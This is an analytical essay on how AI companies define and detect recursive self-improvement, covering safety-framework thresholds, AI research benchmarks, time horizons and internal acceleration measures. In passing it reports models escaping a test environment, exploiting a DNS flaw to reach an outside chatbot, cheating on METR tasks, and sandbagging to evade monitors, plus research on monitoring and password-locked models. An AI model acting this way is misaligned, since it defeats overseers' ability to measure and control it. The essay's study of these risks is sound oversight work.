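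The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, and it covered models that could speed up progress as well as those that already had. The current version gives no number or dates, so the company has to decide how much faster counts as "substantially" and which years to compare with. The current definition also excludes models that could accelerate research but have not yet been used to do so.

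Google DeepMind can use its own rate of progress as evidence of what a model can do in AI research. The company explains that it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into this research than it does, so its own experience should be a rough guide. With biological weapons, by contrast, an attacker might work harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from a model.

For acceleration, Google DeepMind recommends level 3 on a security scale drawn up by RAND, which includes measures to stop any one person from accessing the model's weights on their own. It expects most of the speed-up to come from many models built into the company's workflows, and someone who stole only the weights would not have that setup. For automation, it recommends level 4, which is intended to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, because someone with enough chips could use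 such a model to quickly develop much more powerful ones.

At either level, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept it before any external deployment or "high-risk internal deployment". Including internal deployment is important because a company can speed up its research without releasing anything. The requirement doesn't apply to further development, so the company could keep training a model before the safety case was finished, provided it judged the security adequate.

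Version 3.1 also introduced an earlier warning level for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. When a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind regularly assesses the risk from misalignment, including in internal use. Governments might not hear about any of this. The company aims to inform the authorities if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If it considers its safeguards sufficient, it has no reason under this provision to report that a model has reached a critical level.

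### The Institute for Security and Technology's dividing line

When the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced its work on self-improvement in August 2026, it said that nobody had agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the initial grant as $875,000. The money is from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that opposes the race to build self-improving AI, while IST plans to develop its guidance with AI companies, among others.

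Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article of a series, how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute's definition suggests where the boundary lies, since it requires a system to become meaningfully more capable and the gains to compound. Under this definition, a model that writes training code for its successor is doing routine development if the successor is no better at developing the next model.

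The companies' lines mostly concern how much a model can do or how fast progress has become. Jackson's question about configurations also covers how a company has connected the model to its tools, code and computing power. The same model could be a programmer's assistant at one company and part of a recursive loop at another, so asking about configurations could reveal a problem earlier. If each round made the next one 5% faster, the gains would compound from the start, but an inspector looking for Anthropic's threshold would find nothing until progress had doubled in speed, after about 14 rounds.

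"Meaningfully more capable" and "compounding" are hard to establish from a few model generations. With three or four data points, a steady gain of 5% a round could easily be noise. A government could use the institute's line to decide where to look more closely, but it would need something easier to measure before restricting a company.

### A model that doubles the pace

Suppose that AI progress is twice as fast for a full year, entirely because of a company's new model, while people still choose every project and decide what to do with the results. The company's pace in 2024 was the same as its average from 2018 to 2024, so the speedup is the same measured against either one.

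Companies already work in a similar way. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction.

| Line | What counts | Does the model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As much help as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Almost certainly |
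| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Not on speed, and probably not on ability |
| Anthropic, current | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Yes |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (until February 2026) | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | Not necessarily |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
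| Google DeepMind, automation | Full automation of any team that improves AI capabilities | Not shown |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Each improved system makes further improvements, and the gains compound | Only if the pace keeps rising |

The model comfortably exceeds OpenAI's High level. With λ at 0.6, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as much research labour, equivalent to giving every researcher two equally good colleagues. The model falls well short of the Critical level's speed test. OpenAI's example of that test is a generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At double that pace, this company would need ten weeks.

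The automation levels are harder to judge because they depend on what the model can do, not on what the company lets it do. People might choose the projects because the model chooses badly, or because the company wants to keep people in charge. In the second case, the model might already be able to replace a whole team, and the company would have to test it without human direction to find out.

Crossing these lines would have modest consequences. OpenAI would need High-level security and safeguards. Google DeepMind would need level 3 security, or security it judged adequate for other reasons, and a safety case before external or high-risk internal use. Anthropic would have to address the risk in its reports. None of these policies would automatically require the company to stop training the next model if its security was good enough.

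The policies would also treat a company much the same if it let the model choose the projects without changing the pace of research. Someone who fears losing control would consider that more important than a change in pace. The speed thresholds suit a government that worries about having too little time to react, but one that worries about control would need a separate threshold for how much of the research people still direct.

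### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of what might happen if a model reached Critical for self-improvement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but let other work continue. It later prepared the model for release with stronger safeguards.

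By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects the slowdown to the unreleased model that had escaped its testing environment in July. OpenAI gave that incident and Astra's cyber skills as the two main reasons, and added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. The precautions were expensive, with monitoring alone adding about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

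A month later, on 20 September, another model that was working on a training task involving search found a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report, monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

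During that pause, OpenAI published guidelines for future training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The main decision would come earlier than in a release review, since the company would have to justify training the model at all.

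OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a system in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

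That wouldn't have helped much in September, when most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. In August OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts, after which staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show the alert was a false alarm. The September response took about five times as long.

The move into internal deployment matters most for self-improvement. According to 日本時事新聞, an internally deployed model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI describes the move as a major change in risk. The company tests the model's alignment beforehand and monitors all its internal use. These checks look for harmful behaviour, such as leaking data or evading restrictions. A well-behaved model that made research five times as fast could pass them, so OpenAI would still need its self-improvement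 threshold to detect the acceleration.

### Companies that judge themselves

The main objection in the May essay on OpenAI's red line is that the company certifies itself. The system card for GPT-5.5, a public report on the model's tests, lists outside evaluators for biology, cyber capability and sandbagging (when a model scores below its real ability on a test). The US government's testing centre took part in the biology and cyber evaluations. Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. According to the essay, independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed the line, because OpenAI has a large commercial interest in continuing.

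*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, makes a similar criticism. It considers the update an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

Vague wording adds to the problem. When OpenAI's model broke into another company's systems in July, outside experts asked whether it had already reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if it hadn't, OpenAI "needs to say much more" about how the threshold works. That threshold is fairly concrete, since it concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Disputes over what counts as a "superhuman" research scientist would probably be worse.

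Companies can also relax their requirements in response to competitors. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) drew attention to such a clause in OpenAI's revised framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's framework lets it accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. If several companies had such a clause and all were behind on security, each could use the others' weak security to justify its own.

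Anthropic made the largest change. Under its earlier policy, it would have paused training if it couldn't adequately protect a model that had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 dropped this unilateral commitment, two weeks after the company had written that the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming hard to rule out. The timing looks bad, although a complete rewrite of the policy must have taken longer than that.

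Anthropic (2026) separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The company also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and made this explicit in version 3.1.

Critics were not satisfied, and on 18 November, around the time Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared the same day. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving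 AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

Anthropic's argument against pausing while others continue has some merit, especially if a competitor is only months behind. But the argument concerns what to do after crossing a line, and doesn't justify letting the company decide by itself whether it has crossed one. Outside verification would reduce Anthropic's lead much less than a pause would. The METR assessment was a step in that direction, but Anthropic commissioned it and controlled which evidence the public could see. Freedom to pause is also a much weaker assurance than a commitment to pause, because the company would be making the choice when it had the most to lose by stopping.

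Both companies say they want binding rules that would apply to their competitors too. In June, Anthropic's chief executive proposed compulsory third-party testing. In a policy statement, OpenAI calls for mandatory national requirements based on capability and backs four California bills, including one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Such laws could take the decision about a threshold away from the company, but only if they specified what assessors should measure. Otherwise, an independent auditor applying the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates" would have to choose a baseline, as Google DeepMind must.

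## What can tests of a model show?

An auditor judging whether a model can do AI research would probably start with a test. Testers usually give an agent a task, some starting code, a fixed amount of computing power and a time limit. The agent works alone, and a program scores the result. Human experts attempt the same task under similar conditions so the testers know what a good score is.

A model's success at a task in a test is good evidence that it can do that kind of work. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools, or the model may have performed below its real ability.

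### Making code faster

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, is the best-known early example. Its seven tasks include speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on an AI chip), repairing a damaged model, and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at these tasks.

Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested code much faster than the experts did, but they made worse use of extra time. Depending on the limit chosen, a reviewer could have concluded that AI in 2024 had overtaken human researchers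 or that it was far behind them.

Models have since become much better at this kind of work, as shown by Mythos Preview's result in Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code. METR now uses a test called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with easily verified results, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well on this test.

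These tests leave people out, although most AI research still involves them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that included them. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Unlike asking staff how much a model helps them, random assignment separates the model's effect from the skill of the people who choose to use it. But the study covered a single task, and because it compared two models with each other, it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

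### Reproducing papers and doing open-ended research

Reproducing a published paper involves more steps than speeding up a script. In *PaperBench* (2025), Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to rebuild the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Graders followed detailed checklists that the papers' authors helped write, and the best agent earned about 21% of the marks. That agent used a model from 2024, so the score is long out of date. However good the model, the test also starts after the original researchers have found a good question, chosen a method and established that it works.

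Open-ended tests leave more of those decisions to the agent. In METR's Sunlight task, the agent does its own research and writes a report. This work has no single right answer, so people usually have to judge it, which is slow and makes results harder to compare.

Models are noticeably weaker at open-ended research than at software tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. The same model had solved software tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved.

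METR later asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own staff's job. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rates models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Perhaps a design can be competent without being worth using. The models are improving at this too, but two rough grades a year apart aren't enough to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to determine.

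### Building better agents

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an ability closer to self-improvement by asking AI agents to build other agents. Each builder has 12 or 24 hours, depending on the subject, to write a program that gets the best possible results from a smaller, fixed model. It can submit versions to an evaluation service, which reports how well they do on practice problems. The finished program is then tested on a hidden set of problems.

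Lu and colleagues ran each builder three times in each subject and compared the average score with that of a program written by people.

| Subject | Human-built program | Best AI-built program | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 73.3% | 78.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 59.7% | 57.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Competitive programming | 55.5% | 55.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
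| Repairing software | 63.7% | 60.9% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Command-line work | 32.6% | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.7 |

The table makes the builders look better than they were overall, because it includes only the best one in each subject. The models' programs beat the human-built one in only five of the 39 combinations of model and subject, and one of those wins, in competitive programming, was negligible. The builders were also unreliable. Opus 4.6's three attempts at a software repair program scored 60%, 51% and 22%. Some programs scored nothing because they ran out of time before saving any answers.

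For software repair and command-line work, Lu and colleagues compared the AI builders' programs with established ones by expert developers. For the other three subjects, the only human-built program they describe is a minimal one with standard prompts. People who spent 12 hours on the problem could presumably have done better, so the AI builders' record in those subjects is less impressive than it looks.

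But these results are from June and may understate what models can do now. The command-line score rose from 26% with Opus 4.6 to 39% with Opus 4.7, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models.

Even a perfect score would not demonstrate recursive self-improvement, because the builder improves the software around a different, weaker model and does not change either model's weights. Nothing it builds is then used to do the next round of building. Lu and colleagues point to PostTrainBench as a counterpart benchmark that tests whether agents can carry out post-training, which does change a model's weights.

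### The time horizon

Scores from such different tests are hard to combine. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring tasks on a common scale, by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two experts finish a task in four and nine hours, it counts as a six-hour task. METR then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form:

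chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 0.87, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take about 2.4 hours, 35% of 24-hour tasks, and 23% of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do. The people are also new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project could be much quicker. The model doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between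 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown very quickly, and so has the uncertainty about them. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Three months later, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the range is about five times the bottom for the earlier model and more than 12 times for the later one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reports the Opus 4.6 figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

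The ranges widened because the models were nearing the limit of what the test could measure. The version METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In May it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

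METR updated the test in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which cover much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, the exponential growth continues on tasks with checkable answers. But timing people on very long tasks is expensive, and METR had to estimate how long the added tasks take. If the time horizon keeps doubling about every four months, models will catch up with a new set of tasks four times as long as the current horizon in only eight months.

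### What system cards report

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card with the results of its tests. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It raised the rating from very low because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Anthropic also reports that METR examined the model's AI research ability and reached findings consistent with the company's own assessment.

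METR's own tests were only a small part of that external check. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a few tasks, including Sunlight and the NanoGPT test. It relied mostly on scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of the company's staff. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The findings may still be correct, but METR isn't a fully independent second source if most of its evidence comes from the company under review.

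Later that month, METR (2026) tried to determine whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of Opus 5.5 can help answer the first question but not the second, which is about the company's past work with other models.

With Mythos 5.2, it became more obvious that testing a model isn't enough to understand the company developing it. Based on tests and some information from Anthropic, METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision because, a few days before the release, METR had estimated from inside Anthropic that AI was speeding up the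 company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its test summary, METR refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for a broader picture.

Both of METR's findings can be right, because a model that can't replace a research team may still make the team much faster. A reviewer who tested only for full automation would miss that speedup.

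### From test tasks to real work

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their models do on employees' real work, and the results are far weaker than those on benchmarks. In November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the company figures with time horizons that others had extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's figures imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

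The exact ratios are doubtful. The benchmark figures are extrapolated, and for the best models they go beyond the range where METR considered its own measurements reliable in May. Naam addresses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, in which case failures on them would make the model look worse than it is. Naam's calculation isn't the only evidence that real work is harder, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) at Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's own work. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

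This is partly because a test's instructions contain everything the agent needs, and a program can check whether it succeeded. Real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge, and colleagues who may disagree about what they want. Training adds to the difference, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so companies improve their models most on the kind of task that is easiest to put in a test.

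A model's ability to choose what to study is especially hard to test, because it can take months to learn whether a choice was good. In Anthropic's biology tests, Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz. The model overestimated the novelty of ideas that differed only slightly from existing work. An AI researcher with that weakness could run many experiments efficiently and learn little from them. But a company can avoid much of the damage by letting people choose the experiments, so a model with weak judgement could still speed up research.

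A test can also be too easy to show how good a very capable model is. METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. Using other evidence as well, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion gives a reviewer a much weaker basis for a decision than a test the model clearly failed.

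Most tests also measure a single agent with a modest budget, while a company can run thousands of agents. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem in 10% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. Then 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. If the success rate were 1%, 500 attempts would have about a 99% chance, and an AI company could easily afford that many for an important problem.

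Extra attempts help much less if they all fail for the same reason, as GPT-5's did on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. They also help less when nobody can quickly tell which result is good. If every attempt requires a large training run, the company may not have enough chips for many of them. A single agent's score can therefore greatly understate what a company could achieve in writing faster code, and still be of little use for predicting how well a thousand agents would plan research.

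### Cheating

A model can inflate its score by exploiting the test. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs with cheating.

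Counting every such run as a failure could also be misleading, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Finding a flaw in the test environment takes some skill too, though it is the kind of skill that a cyber review is meant to measure.

Lu and colleagues expected cheating in the Meta-Agent Challenge, so they kept the answers on a separate system. An AI auditor flagged five runs, and the defences prevented all five from gaining anything. To check the auditor, the researchers ran eight trials in which they withheld an access key the finished program needed. The builders broke the rules in seven of these trials, and the auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

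### Scores that are too low

For a security review, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the government could approve a model it should have examined more closely. Either the model or its developer can deliberately lower the score, which is called sandbagging. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could train its model to do badly on familiar tests, or give testers a weaker version than the one its own staff use.

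OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model can deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in adversarial tests designed to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes avoided detection by strategically underperforming and in other cases avoided it while carrying out specific sabotage tasks.

These findings aren't evidence that Astra was trying to hide its ability from a government. OpenAI stresses that they come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But a developer that wanted a low score could train or instruct its model to behave the same way.

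The drop was associated with ethical doubts in Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI thinks the model could reasonably have refused some of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The drop isn't evidence that Astra was trying to hide its ability from a government. A test of AI research ability might resemble the capabilities framing more closely and avoid the drop. But OpenAI found only that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, not exactly what caused it, so testers can't predict which other descriptions would lower a model's score.

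This is harder to rule out if a model can tell that it is being tested. Test tasks are often neater than real ones, so a model may recognise them. The system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on "verbalized grader awareness", which covers cases where the model mentions a grader. That measure would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

### Checks on a test result

Testers can look for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, by reading a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had another AI review GPT-5's reasoning when it tested the model. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging.

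This check has become less reliable. According to eWeek, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra can better control what it writes. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models, not only OpenAI's, increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals. The institute added that other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring a model's reasoning.

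Testers can also change the conditions and see whether the score changes. They could present the same tasks as safety research, capabilities research or ordinary office work, and compare the scores. They can ask for a version without the usual safeguards, so that they don't mistake refusals for inability. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's unedited reasoning.

A more intrusive method is to train the model briefly on good solutions. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality examples were often enough to restore the ability without the password. Models that learn to hide an ability on their own might respond differently. Reviewers would also need permission to train the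 model, whereas METR's evaluations of Claude this autumn relied on ordinary access through an interface for sending the model tasks and reading its answers.

METR also asks developers whether its measurements could be misleading. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 made METR more confident in its results. Such answers help catch mistakes, such as a test with the wrong settings, but they are much less useful when the developer wants a low score, unless the reviewer can check them against the company's records. If a model scores poorly on AI research while the company's researchers give it their hardest experiments, the reviewer should doubt the score.

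## Is AI already speeding up AI research inside the companies?

AI companies know things about their own research that no test of a model can measure, such as who wrote the code, who planned the experiments and how much each new model improved on the last. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published some of this information in 2026. There are five measures, listed here from the weakest evidence of recursive self-improvement to the strongest: the share of code that AI writes, the output of each engineer, the share of research that AI leads, the research speed-up (how many times faster AI capability advances than it would without AI), and a rise in that speed-up from one generation of models to the next.

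Only a growing speed-up can show that the gains compound. AI could write all of a company's code and lead most of its research, doubling the company's pace of progress, without that pace ever rising further.

### The share of code that AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In September 2026, it was more than 90%, according to the company's October securities filing, cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

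Part of the apparent rise between May and September could come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The 80% figure includes only lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude, and it says its tracing has gaps. Its leaders had already estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

Google's share of AI-written code has also climbed quickly, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and later 75%, with people reviewing the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But a high share of AI-written code can coincide with little or no speed-up in research. In October 2026, when AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, the company reported no significant acceleration of its AI research.

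One reason is that typing code was never most of the work. If it took up a quarter of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to zero, the researcher would be only 1.33 times as fast. Someone also has to check what the AI writes. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, so Claude now reviews proposed changes too. Anthropic estimates that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, leaving the rest for people to find.

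### Output per engineer

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. By the third quarter, according to the securities filing, daily code per engineer exceeded 45 times the 2024 level.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. The company may have counted differently in the filing, but research productivity could not plausibly have risen that much. In August, midway through that quarter, Anthropic still said that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. Beyond a certain point, the amount of code seems to be a very poor measure of the pace of research.

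AI also makes it practical to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company got a more reliable system for very little labour, but it didn't save four years of research, because it probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the task for that long. The value of the added reliability is much harder to express as a speedup multiple.

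The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between activity and results among programmers outside the AI companies (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap could be smaller at an AI company, because customers and release schedules matter less to an internal research team than to an ordinary software firm. But the team's experiments can still pile up while it waits for chips or for someone to interpret the results.

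### Asking the staff

In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic also asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. This is a better question than how much code they wrote, because it excludes the extra work that AI makes possible. However, Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR research has found that developers can overestimate the benefit.

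*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, tested whether AI speeds up software development. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

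That slowdown is out of date, since the developers were using tools from early 2025 on code they already knew very well. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the range ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less time, and the range included no effect.

The follow-up probably understates the benefit of AI. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were less likely to enter the trial. METR concluded that the trial's design no longer worked well and that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

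The more durable finding is that the developers misjudged their own speed. They believed they had worked faster when they had worked more slowly, so a survey that reports a small speed-up can't establish that there was any. A reported median of four times is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the true figure could easily be two or three times.

Scientists in other fields report much smaller savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and academic researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that is the same work done about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists mostly spent the saved time on more research, and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need to verify what AI produces. AI researchers can test many of their hypotheses on a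 computer, which should make their backlog easier to clear than a biologist's. But Anthropic also describes having far more new ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue.

### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate is more informative than a count of code because it covers whole tasks. However, Anthropic's own models rated the work.

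The rise in the share of tasks Claude leads, from under 1% to 26% in six months, could overstate its improvement, because Claude counts as leading a task once it does most of it. If "most" means more than half, a model that goes from doing 45% of each task to doing 55% is only slightly more useful, but the share of tasks it leads jumps from zero to 100%. Real tasks vary, so the jump would be less abrupt, but a modest improvement could still produce a large change in the share.

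The share of tasks Claude leads can also rise without any change to existing work. If people lead 100 tasks and Claude then takes on 35 small jobs that nobody would have done before, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, while the original 100 proceed as before. How far this applies to Anthropic depends on whether it weights tasks by their importance or by the time they would take a person.

Using Claude as the rater is a further weakness. Claude may share the blind spots of the model it is rating, and it might overrate work that looks complete. Anthropic could check this by having researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Even a rater that consistently rated work too highly could still detect a trend, provided Anthropic used the same rater throughout.

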